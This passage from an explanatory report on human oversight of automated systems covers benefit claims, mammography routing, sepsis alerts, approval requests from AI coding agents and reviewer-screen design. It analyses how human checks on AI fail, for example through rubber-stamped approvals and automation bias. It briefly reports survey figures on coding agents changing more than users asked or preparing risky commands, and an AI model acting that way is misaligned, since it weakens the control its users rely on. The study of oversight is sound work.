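Learning to defer deals with this by estimating where the person is strong as well as where the software is weak. Madras and colleagues introduced the approach in 2018, and Mozannar and Sontag worked out the best possible rule for a person of constant reliability in 2020. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026), which extends their result, sets out the cost that training tries to minimise. If the software decides a case, the cost is 1 when the software is wrong and 0 when it is right. If it defers, the cost is 1 when the person is wrong and 0 when the person is right. The average cost is lowest if the software defers whenever

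P(person is right | x) > P(software is right | x)

where x is everything the software knows about the case. If reviews cost something, the person's advantage has to exceed k/L as well. Under this rule the office keeps the self-employed claims automated and passes on the missing payslips. As *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) puts it, a case should go to the expert when it is ambiguous in a way that favours the expert, and ambiguity alone is not enough.

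Both approaches need calibrated confidence scores. Scores are calibrated if the software is right on about 90% of the claims it scores at 90%, and likewise at other levels. An office can check this by having experienced staff decide afresh a sample of claims from each band of scores. But calibration alone does not make scores useful for choosing which claims to review. If software is right on 95% of claims and scores every claim at 95%, its scores are perfectly calibrated but give no reason to review one claim over another.

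A deployer also cannot rely on the software to pass unusual claims to a person. The EDPS lists the belief that it will do so among the false assumptions about oversight, because even a system that registers high uncertainty will carry on unless someone has built a way to hand the case over. A claim unlike anything in the software's training data may also get a high score. Offices therefore benefit from written rules that apply whatever the score, such as one that sends every claim mentioning undocumented hardship to a caseworker.

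Learning to defer needs much more data on human errors than a threshold does. For a threshold, the office needs only the caseworkers' average error rate. To learn where caseworkers are strong, it needs many claims of each type that have both a caseworker's decision and a correct answer from someone else. Once the office starts deferring, it gets new data of this kind only from the claims it defers. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) addresses this problem for a system that must learn human accuracy from feedback that arrives late and covers only some cases. It also describes extensions to several experts, where the rule chooses both whether to defer a case and who gets it. A benefit office could use such a rule to send claims involving foreign pensions to the caseworker who knows about them.

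The mix of cases must also stay reasonably stable, since all these estimates are based on past cases. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* allows the expert's reliability to change over time, as it would if trainees replaced half the caseworkers. It still assumes a fixed relationship between the facts of a case and the right answer. A new income limit would break that assumption, and software that kept applying last year's limit could be wrong with high confidence.

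Few offices will have the data that learning to defer requires when they start. A threshold with some written rules is a reasonable beginning, provided the office records how well its caseworkers do on each type of claim and stops sending them the types that the software handles better.

### The benefit office's doubtful claims

The office's older software makes 500 errors in 10,000 claims a month. Suppose 8,000 claims get a high confidence score and contain 160 of the errors, an error rate of 2%. The other 2,000 get a low score and contain 340, an error rate of 17%. Caseworkers review only the low-confidence claims, with the same 60% catch rate and 3% false override rate as before. They correct 204 errors and leave 136. They also wrongly override about 50 of the 1,660 correct outputs. With the 160 errors in the unreviewed claims, the office ends the month with about 346 wrong decisions.

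| Arrangement | Claims reviewed | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 500 |
| Review everything, c = 60%, f = 3% | 10,000 | 485 |
| Review low-confidence claims, c = 60%, f = 3% | 2,000 | 346 |
| Review low-confidence claims, c = 80%, f = 3% | 2,000 | 278 |
| Review low-confidence claims without a single mistake | 2,000 | 160 |

Reviewing a fifth of the claims avoids 154 errors, while reviewing all of them avoided 15. At ten minutes a file, the review time per error avoided falls from about 110 hours to a little over two. In the other 8,000 claims, caseworkers corrected 96 errors but introduced 235, because by the break-even rule their reviews reduce errors only where more than about 4.8% of outputs are wrong.

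The office could use some of the time it saves for longer reviews. If this raised the catch rate to 80%, about 278 wrong decisions would remain. Spending twice as long on each file would still take only two-fifths of the hours that universal review took.

Caseworkers' catch rate could be higher or lower on doubtful claims than on all claims, and it's hard to guess which. Claims that are hard for the software to decide may also be hard for people. If caseworkers caught only 40% of the errors in them, about 414 wrong decisions would remain, still fewer than under universal review. But errors are no longer rare when caseworkers see only doubtful claims, which should help them find a larger share.

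Better reviewing cannot correct the 160 confident errors, which make up almost half of the 346 wrong decisions and well over half of the 278. If the software wrongly refuses a family with a confidence score of 99%, nobody reviews the claim unless the family appeals. Caseworkers with a 60% catch rate correct only 41% of all 500 errors, so a manager who quotes the 60% overstates the protection that claimants have. Gaube and colleagues distinguish handover, in which people take over when a system reaches the limit of its competence, from error detection, in which people identify wrong outputs. A confidence threshold provides handover, so to find the confident errors the office has to audit claims that the threshold does not select.

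### Routing mammograms by risk

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* describes a Swedish trial that tested this kind of routing on more than 100,000 women. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, and many countries are short of radiologists. In the trial, called Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), Lång, Josefsson and colleagues used an AI score to decide which mammograms needed a second reader.

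A breast cancer screening trial randomly assigned women at four sites to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination without AI. In the other group, a commercial system, Transpara, scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists knew the score. For scores of 8 to 10, they first read the image unmarked, then saw the system's marks on suspicious areas. In the first part of the trial, the AI failed to produce a score in 0.8% of cases. These examinations went through the standard double reading, so a software failure led to more human attention.

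Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. With AI, they did 44.2% fewer readings (61,248 versus 109,692), and the false-positive rate was about the same in both groups.

The interim analysis by Lång and colleagues, on the first 80,000 women, indicates how well the score separated examinations with cancer from those without. In the AI group, 7% of examinations had a score of 10, and these contained 208 of the 244 cancers that screening found, or one cancer per 14 examinations. The 92% that a single radiologist read contained the other 36. Among examinations scored 1 to 7, radiologists found one cancer in about every 5,000.

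The radiologists recalled 440 women from this group for further tests, of whom 36 had cancer and 404 did not. Ignoring reading time, and assuming that nobody would otherwise have recalled any of these women, the single reading did more good than harm if missing a cancer is more than about 11 times as bad as an unnecessary recall. Many people would accept that ratio. The radiologists also had some information beyond the image, since about a quarter of the recalls rested on symptoms the women had reported.

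Detection rates cannot show whether the routing is safe, because a programme could find more harmless cancers while missing dangerous ones. The trial's primary outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, counted 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The AI-supported procedure passed because the interval's upper limit, an 18% increase, was just below the 20% increase the researchers had decided in advance to accept. ecancer reported in *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) that the AI reduces these diagnoses by 12%. That figure is based on 82 cases with AI and 93 without, and its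 confidence interval runs from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase.

The share of cancers found at screening rose significantly, from 73.8% to 80.5%, with the same specificity. Some of the extra cancers were in situ (68 with AI and 45 without), meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and a few of those might never have caused trouble. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that none of the trial's analyses had deaths or overdiagnosis as an endpoint.

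It is also unclear how much the routing itself contributed. Removing a second reader is very unlikely to increase the number of cancers found, so the gain presumably came from the marks and the scores. Lång and colleagues intended the scores to make radiologists less likely to recall women at low risk and more suspicious of images at high risk. They found no sign of harm from this but warned that reliance on the AI could grow over time. All the readings took place at one centre with one AI system, and most of the radiologists were experienced.

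Confident errors also occur in mammography. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared Transpara 1.7, the version used in the MASAI trial, with a newer one on past examinations. The older version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found but only 45.0% of interval cancers, compared with 93.5% and 44.5% for the newer version. Under the trial's rule, more than half of the interval cancers would therefore be among the examinations that get one reader, with either version. Not all of these are mistakes, because ecancer cites estimates that radiologists could have spotted only 20–30% of interval cancers on the earlier mammogram. Still, deployers should not assume that a new version that does better on the cases people already catch also does better on those they miss.

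Sending fewer cases to people can save less labour than the drop in cases suggests. A radiologist reads a screening mammogram in 30 to 60 seconds and has many other duties. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* estimated that even halving the number of readings would have a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload at Norwegian breast centres.

In the MASAI trial, at least one person read every woman's mammogram, and the AI decided only which ones got a second reader. The benefit office's threshold leaves 8,000 claims with no human reviewer, so the trial doesn't support automating the cases its system is confident about.

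### Alerts for rare events

Many systems only alert a person when something seems wrong, and don't decide cases themselves. The designer still has to choose the threshold for an alert, and the results surprise people if the event the system is meant to detect is rare.

Take a condition that affects 1% of patients and an alarm with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, which means that it goes off for 90% of the patients who have the condition and stays silent for 90% of those who don't. Among 10,000 patients, 100 have the condition and 90 of them trigger an alert. Of the 9,900 healthy patients, 990 trigger one as well. Staff therefore get 1,080 alerts, of which 90 are true, or about 8%. In general, the share of alerts that are true, known as precision or positive predictive value, is

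sensitivity × prevalence / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

With a prevalence of 10%, half of the same alarm's alerts would be correct. A hospital can't change the prevalence, but it can raise the threshold. If a higher threshold gives 60% sensitivity and 99% specificity, staff get 159 alerts, of which 60 (38%) are true, and the alarm misses 40 patients instead of 10.

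The lower threshold detects more patients who need help, but whether it is safer in practice depends on how staff respond to the alerts. If they act on half of the true alerts when there are 1,080 alerts in total, and on nine-tenths when there are 159, they help 45 patients at the lower threshold and 54 at the higher one. These response rates are invented, but leaving response rates out of an evaluation means assuming that people respond equally well to any number of alerts.

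The best-known case involves sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2018 Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released a model that hundreds of American hospitals adopted to warn staff of sepsis. In 2021 Andrew Wong led an external validation, a test by people other than the developer on a hospital's own patients. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that it found an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in other validations of the first version. One suspected reason for the poor results is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. An alert that depends on a doctor having ordered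 antibiotics adds little to what the doctor already suspected.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can train on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The second version performed better, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version.

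Precision depended on the site as well as the model. Sepsis was more than twice as common among the patients studied at the University of Michigan as among those at MetroHealth in Cleveland, but precision was lower at Michigan (13% against 20%) because specificity was lower (83% against 96%). The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or hardly any.

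The better model still creates a lot of work for staff. To catch one case of sepsis that would begin within the next 12 hours, a hospital would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts. Wong and colleagues simulated a rule that suppresses further alerts about a patient for eight hours after the first. It substantially reduced the number of alerts but could not make them more accurate. They suggest a bedside check by a nurse or a short team meeting to sort true alerts from false ones, and a watchlist for patients who are at risk over their whole stay, which would require four to eight flags per case of sepsis. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

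Alert fatigue is hard to measure in such a setting, even when it is easy to suspect. Hospitals often look at the override rate, here the share of alerts that staff dismiss, but it is as poor a measure of staff judgement as it was of the bail judges' judgement. At Michigan, staff who judged every flagged patient correctly would have dismissed 87% of them. To detect fatigue, a hospital has to separate true alerts from false ones and check whether staff dismiss a growing share of the true ones.

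### Approval requests from AI agents

AI agents are programs in which a language model carries out a task in many steps, for example by editing files and running commands. Many of them ask the user's permission before every action of certain kinds, whether or not the action is harmful. The share of requests the user should refuse is therefore the share of those actions that are harmful. If one command in 500 would do damage, the user has to review the 499 harmless ones just as carefully to catch it.

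Developers who write software with agents have the most experience of this. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 of them in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of these developers, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for access to the internet, external services or connected tools.

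Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. Chance could easily produce that difference, so general carelessness does not explain these approvals. Reviewing code cannot replace reviewing actions, because a command can delete data, or a file read can expose a password, without leaving any trace in the code. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to look less closely at the requests that still needed approval. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. This gap barely changed after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents, in case heavy users both heard of more incidents and approved more requests.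 Warning people about the risks is therefore unlikely to be enough.

These are self-reports from volunteers, many of them recruited through social media, so the exact percentages may not hold for developers in general. They also don't measure how many harmful actions got through. Interviews in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest how the habit forms. One developer paid less attention to permission requests as they became familiar, and another often approved them without much thought when rushing.

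Wu and colleagues cite data from millions of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which experienced users switched on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often. This fits the survey, where 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. These users may have moved from approving single actions to supervising the work as a whole. That could be a sensible use of attention, or it could cause them to miss the rare dangerous command. Developers' reasons for stepping in suggest some risk of the latter. While 65% had done so because the agent misunderstood the task and 51% because it changed more than they had asked for, only 34% had done so because it was about to run a risky command.

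Some researchers blame the design of these products. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that coding agents leave users to verify the output by tedious manual work, and that they should produce material to make checking easier, such as a short summary of how a data pipeline treats missing values. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) adds that people review less well when requests are too frequent or time is short. A busy user who must either answer every request or switch them all off will be tempted to switch them off, and she then loses the full control that the design seemed to give her. Some of the burden would remain under any design, because somebody has to understand what the agent has done. In the survey, 59% of respondents found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they had not written.

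Chow's rule suggests that the user should review a request only if the agent is fairly likely to be wrong or a mistake would do great harm. Few requests meet either condition. A deployer can combine several arrangements that follow from this rule.

A user can review the plan before the agent starts. One decision then covers dozens of actions, and misunderstandings are easiest to correct at that point. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users by the designers of a coding tool. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. The agent should have to stop again if it departs from the plan, because otherwise the user's approval is of little use.

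The deployer can also require approval for irreversible actions, such as deleting records, sending a letter to a claimant or making a payment. L is large for these actions, so it makes sense to ask even if the agent is nearly always right. Wu and colleagues found that 65% of developers wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code. The type of action doesn't always show whether its effects can be undone. Reading a file changes nothing on the computer, for example, but it can expose a password, and that leak can't be reversed.

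Deployers can rule out some actions beforehand, so the agent doesn't need to request approval for them. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had marked directories the agent could not touch and commands it could not use. Limits like these don't depend on anyone's attention, and they reduce the number of requests without expanding what the agent may do.

For routine actions that the user can reverse, the deployer can have someone check a random sample afterwards. This requires a record of what the agent did, and only 20% of the developers in the survey kept or audited one. The sample must also be large enough. If 1% of routine actions are faulty, a reviewer who checks 50 has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one faulty action, and needs to check about 300 for a 95% chance. Sampling finds problems only after they happen, so it suits actions whose effects someone can still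 correct at the time of the review.

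## Designing what the reviewer sees, and when

When a caseworker reviews a doubtful claim, her chance of catching a mistake depends partly on the design of the screen. The benefit office chooses whether she reads the proposed refusal before or after the payslip, whether a percentage or a warning appears beside it, and how much work it takes to disagree. Any of these choices can help her catch more mistakes, but some also take up time she needs for the next file or lead her to overturn more correct outputs.

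### Who judges first

Anchoring is the tendency of a first opinion or number to pull later judgements towards it. A caseworker who first reads that a family's income is over the limit may search the file for income and overlook that one payslip covers two months. The obvious remedy is to have her judge the claim before she sees the system's recommendation. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts habitual judgement at the moment of decision so that the person has to reason about the case. Hospitals use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for the same purpose.

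Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three kinds of forcing on 199 online participants. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient richest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI made suggestions but picked the wrong ingredient to replace in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Under the three forcing designs, participants had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, click a button to see it, or give their own answer before seeing it, which they could then revise.

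| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of the AI's errors that participants corrected, although people without any AI did better still on the meals the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The AI was right on three-quarters of the meals, and the averages imply that accuracy on those fell from about 72% to about 67%. This estimate is rough because it uses rounded figures, but it suggests that forcing made participants reject more good advice as well as more bad advice.

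The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer making reviewers answer first over a simple delay. Buçinca and colleagues also found that the more participants liked and trusted a design, the worse they did when the AI was wrong. An office that asks its staff which design they prefer may therefore choose the one with which they catch the fewest errors.

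*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders with 70 American doctors. Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six written cases, using a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with the doctor's. One group saw the AI's diagnoses and proposed next steps before answering. The other group answered first, using ordinary resources such as Google, then gave the AI the case and their answers, and could revise their answers.

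The doctors who answered first scored 75% before consulting the AI and 82% afterwards. Those who saw the AI's view first scored 85%. Chance could explain the three-point gap (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). But the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient.

This result is weaker evidence against judging first than it looks. The AI scored 87% alone, so doctors who moved towards its answers usually improved their own. Among the doctors who answered first, the score for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 12. The trial is less informative about the effect of anchoring on bad advice.

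Having doctors answer first also had an unexpected drawback, because the AI anchored on their diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them beforehand, despite instructions to disregard them, and 3% of the time when it had not. Designers who use a language model should therefore withhold the reviewer's first answer from it until it has produced its own.

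*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a study of 48 physicians published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. The physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI, and the researchers lowered the AI's reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six volunteered that the AI had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly.

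The AI was always wrong in the last block, so the physicians' accuracy there was the share of its errors they caught. Those who judged before seeing the AI's answer caught 52%, and those who saw its answer first caught 65%. Anchoring would have led the second group to catch fewer errors, not more. The researchers deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues in that block, so physicians who judged first may have committed themselves to a misleading cue before seeing the AI's answer. Neely gives no margin of error for the 13-point gap and notes that 38% of the participants were still in training and that most systems fail less abruptly. The study is a reason not to treat judging first as a proven safeguard, but it is not enough evidence to show that judging first does harm.

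Anchoring may also be stronger in the laboratory than at work. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real consultations, researchers tried to tell from physicians' notes whether the physicians had received an AI's assessment of the patient. The notes were almost indistinguishable, which suggests that the physicians did not simply copy the AI, but the result would have been the same if they had ignored it.

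For the benefit office, asking caseworkers to judge before they see the software's answer makes most sense where they do well unaided and the software's errors do serious harm. They could do this for only part of a claim. For example, the screen could ask the caseworker to enter the household's monthly income from the payslips before it displays the software's figure. Her entries would also show how accurate she is without help, which the office needs to know when it decides which claims to send her. The step has become a formality if entries get faster and less accurate over the months, or if caseworkers who disagree with the software nearly always switch to its figure, whether or not that figure is right.

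### Warnings and training

Telling reviewers that a system makes mistakes is easy, but it is a weak protection. The students in Skitka's flight simulator knew that their aid could fail and still followed most of its wrong instructions. A warning banner that appears on every claim also gives the caseworker no information about the claim she is reading. If the software is right 95% of the time, the banner is a false alarm on 19 claims out of 20.

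In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested physicians with much more preparation. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included critical evaluation of their output. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

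Physicians who saw error-free recommendations scored 84.9%, and those who saw the planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These scores are averages over all six cases, so if the whole difference came from the three cases with errors, physicians who saw the errors scored about 23 to 28 points lower on those three. The errors lowered scores even though the physicians had taken the course, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

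Zwaan and colleagues object that such a result shows the effect of wrong information, not of automation. Physicians who heard the same wrong diagnosis from a colleague might have done just as badly. The trial cannot rule this out, because both groups received their recommendations from an AI. The distinction matters for the choice of remedy. If physicians defer because the advice comes from a machine, teaching them about the weaknesses of machines should help, but if any plausible statement would have misled them, they need a way to discover that a particular statement is wrong.

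A newer trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, posted June 2026), gave physicians some help of that kind. Seventy-two trained physicians worked on six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating averaged the output of three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher (1.4 to 13.9) than the group that saw only the recommendations.

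The researchers describe the intervention as a nudge, but the traffic light is also a second opinion on the case. Because the same physicians saw both the benchmark figure and the light, the trial cannot separate their effects. The gain may also be smaller in practice because the researchers planted the errors. Other models probably detect planted errors more easily than errors a language model makes by itself, which they may be prone to make too.

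In the benefit office, a second program could re-read the payslip and flag claims where the two readings differ. But caseworkers might then stop checking unflagged claims. The office would notice this only if it measured the catch rate on unflagged claims separately, because the overall catch rate can rise while the rate on unflagged claims falls.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Designers often add explanations to help reviewers spot errors in the system's reasoning, but an explanation can also simply make the recommendation more convincing. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) reports experiments in which participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. About 100 people worked under each condition, and the AI was about as accurate as people working alone.

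On the beer reviews, unaided participants were 82% accurate. They reached 89% with the AI's recommendation and a confidence score, and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words behind its recommendation. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over the recommendation and confidence score alone in any of the three tasks. Explaining the recommended answer tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and logic questions it lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations helped participants reject wrong recommendations. The AI's mistakes there were obvious to most people, who may have learned to discount its advice.

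For the review tasks, one of the researchers also selected convincing phrases by hand, to test whether the AI's explanations had failed because they were poor. The hand-picked phrases did not significantly improve accuracy either. But on the beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw them called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence score. A deployer should not take praise for an explanation as evidence that it improves accuracy.

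Clinicians also gained little from recommendations in an experiment by Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*. The 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written cases, with or without a recommendation and one of several forms of explanation. The recommendations did not significantly improve their agreement with an expert consensus. In a letter about the experiment, *When is accuracy off-target?*, McCradden (2021) observed that explainability may not meet its ethical ideal, although some AI ethics guidelines treat it as a core principle.

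*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) offers a reason for such disappointing results. People weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it. If reading an explanation is as much work as doing the task, it gives them no new reason to check. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance only where it makes checking much easier.

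In one experiment, 340 online participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Half of the participants also saw the AI's path highlighted, and whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. The highlighting made no clear difference on 10-by-10 or 25-by-25 mazes. On 50-by-50 mazes, participants who saw it accepted fewer wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall. The same path written out as a list of directions did not help. In a small follow-up, 15 people saw the path turn blue where it crossed a wall, and none accepted a wrong suggestion.

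Few explanations reveal errors as reliably as a line drawn through a wall in a maze. In a benefit claim, the closest equivalent is probably the payslip, shown beside the extracted income with the relevant line highlighted. The caseworker can then see that the software has read a two-month total as a monthly wage. A fluent paragraph stating that the income exceeds the limit gives her nothing to check that claim against. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that such text may even increase automation bias, because generative models can produce text that sounds more confident than it should, though the studies it reviewed did not test this directly.

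Another approach is to show reviewers the arguments against a recommendation as well as those for it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 participants questions outside their expertise, on which GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Half of them read the model's arguments for both possible answers before discussing the question with it. This improved their accuracy when the model was wrong, but not overall. As with cognitive forcing, better accuracy when the system is wrong does not show that a design improves joint performance.

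An office can test its software's explanations on claims whose right answers it already knows, hiding the explanation for some of them. If caseworkers agree with the software more often when they see an explanation, and the increase is as large for wrong outputs as for right ones, the explanations persuade them without helping them spot errors.

### Showing how sure the system is

A confidence score that selects claims for review can also show a caseworker which of those claims need the most effort. In the review tasks of *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, the AI was right on 24 of the 25 reviews it was most confident about and on 18 of the other 25, so a participant who saw the scores could concentrate on the half that contained seven of the eight errors. But every group with AI support saw the scores, so the experiments do not show how much the scores added to a bare recommendation. Buçinca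 and colleagues added a confidence figure to the explanation when their AI was uncertain about a suggestion, and performance did not change significantly.

The raw scores in the review tasks were poorly calibrated, which is common with neural networks. The researchers corrected them with isotonic regression, which orders cases with known answers by raw score and calculates how often the system was right at each level. Wherever accuracy falls as the score rises, the method averages neighbouring groups until accuracy no longer falls at any point. The screen then shows the observed accuracy instead of the raw score. A benefit office can make the same correction using the claims its staff have decided afresh as a calibration check.

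Badly calibrated confidence scores can be worse than none. In the earlier example, a review was worth doing if the chance of an error was above 6%. Suppose 500 claims a month involve a new kind of employment contract, and the software shows 97% confidence but is right on only 85% of them. A caseworker who relies on the display infers a 3% chance of error and reviews none of them, so 75 wrong decisions go through. If the software instead shows 80% on claims where it is right 98% of the time, she spends hours reviewing correct decisions and may overturn some of them.

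A confidence label can be accurate on average but wrong for each type of claim. Among claims marked 90%, for example, the software might be right on 97% of ordinary claims but only 70% of those from self-employed people. If three-quarters of the claims are ordinary, the label is accurate for the whole group, but too low for ordinary claims and too high for those from self-employed people. The office should therefore check calibration for each type of claim, and again whenever the rules or the software change.

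A percentage also doesn't show a caseworker what to check. She can act on a note that the March payslip is missing, but from a score of 72% she learns only to be careful. Participants in the review tasks agreed less often with uncertain recommendations when they also saw arguments for the second most likely answer, but their final decisions did not become significantly more accurate. To decide correctly, they also had to be able to find the right answer. If caseworkers override more low-confidence outputs but a smaller share of those overrides are right, the display is making them suspicious without helping them decide.

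### Accepting, overriding and seeing the evidence

Reasoning about effort applies to buttons and menus as well as explanations. If a caseworker checks a claim only when the chance of finding an error seems worth her time, and she would spend ten minutes for a 10% chance, she should also be willing to spend two minutes for a 2% chance. Making checks quicker can therefore lead her to check claims she would otherwise leave unchecked. The reward for being right matters too. In another of the maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer paid 50 cents than when it paid one cent.

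Designers also control how much effort it takes to disagree with the system. Suppose "accept" is already selected and takes one click, while an override opens a form that requires a written reason. The form gives the office a record and may stop a caseworker from overriding on a hunch. But if she has forty files left, she may also accept a refusal she doubts rather than fill in the form.

By the break-even rule, this friction reduces errors only if most of the overrides it deters are wrong. In the office's 2,000 low-confidence claims, caseworkers make 204 right overrides and about 50 wrong ones. If the form deterred a third of each, the office would end the month with about 397 wrong decisions instead of 346. When caseworkers review every output of the improved software, they make 120 right overrides and 294 wrong ones, so deterring a third of each would prevent 58 wrong decisions. An office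 that doesn't yet know how often its overrides are right could require the same small effort to accept or override, such as clicking on the document that decides the claim. The case for equal effort rests on this reasoning, not on an experiment.

Caseworkers may also need more than two buttons. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors who reviewed an AI learning assistant's chats with students. Some found the yes-or-no choice restrictive, and one got around it by referring decisions to teaching assistants. On a benefit screen, a third button could let an unsure caseworker request a missing document or pass the claim to a colleague instead of guessing.

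The caseworker most needs the original evidence, because without it she cannot tell whether the software extracted the right income. Faas and colleagues point out that effective assessment requires judgement at least partly independent of the system, and that people lose this independence when their view of a case comes partly from the system.

Reviewers with access to evidence may still fail to check a recommendation fairly. In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants who read long answers from GPT-4 and then researched them online became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. People who look for confirmation can often find some, so the screen should prominently display the document most likely to contradict the recommendation. If caseworkers rarely open the payslip on claims they accept, or spend five minutes on an override and five seconds on an acceptance,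 they are probably accepting by default.

### What months of reviewing do to people

Most of these experiments lasted about an hour or less, and a screen that keeps someone attentive for an hour may not do so for a year. Even short sessions can be tedious. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about targeted approaches, such as concentrating on borderline grades or on the kinds of answer that the AI graded too generously.

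In Faas and colleagues' study, tutors reviewed an automated assistant's conversations for three months as part of their ordinary jobs. The assistant helped 159 students with statistics exercises, and each tutor had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week. After six weeks, most tutors found the task repetitive, and seven of the eight could not tell whether their feedback had any effect.

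The researchers then changed the interface. A filter let tutors select conversations by features such as length, a shared page let them discuss cases with colleagues, and an inbox showed them comments on their feedback. Tutors could also save conversations for later and send messages to students. The researchers also used the tutors' feedback once to revise the assistant's instructions. Seven tutors valued the filter, and five valued the contact with colleagues. But at the end, all eight still mentioned that the effect of their work was unclear. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface cannot make up for the lack of a closed loop between what reviewers report and what the system does.

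Tutors also lacked a common standard. One realised they had judged similar behaviour in opposite ways in two conversations, and several wanted shared guidance. In a benefit office, such inconsistency would mean that whether a decision was overridden depended on which reviewer handled the case.

The study measured how tutors experienced the work, not how many of the assistant's mistakes they caught, so their approval of the filter does not show that it helped them catch more. Tutors used it to find the most stimulating conversations, which may not be the ones with the most harmful errors. A benefit office could let caseworkers choose the order in which they review doubtful claims but still require them to review every one.

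### One screen, before and after

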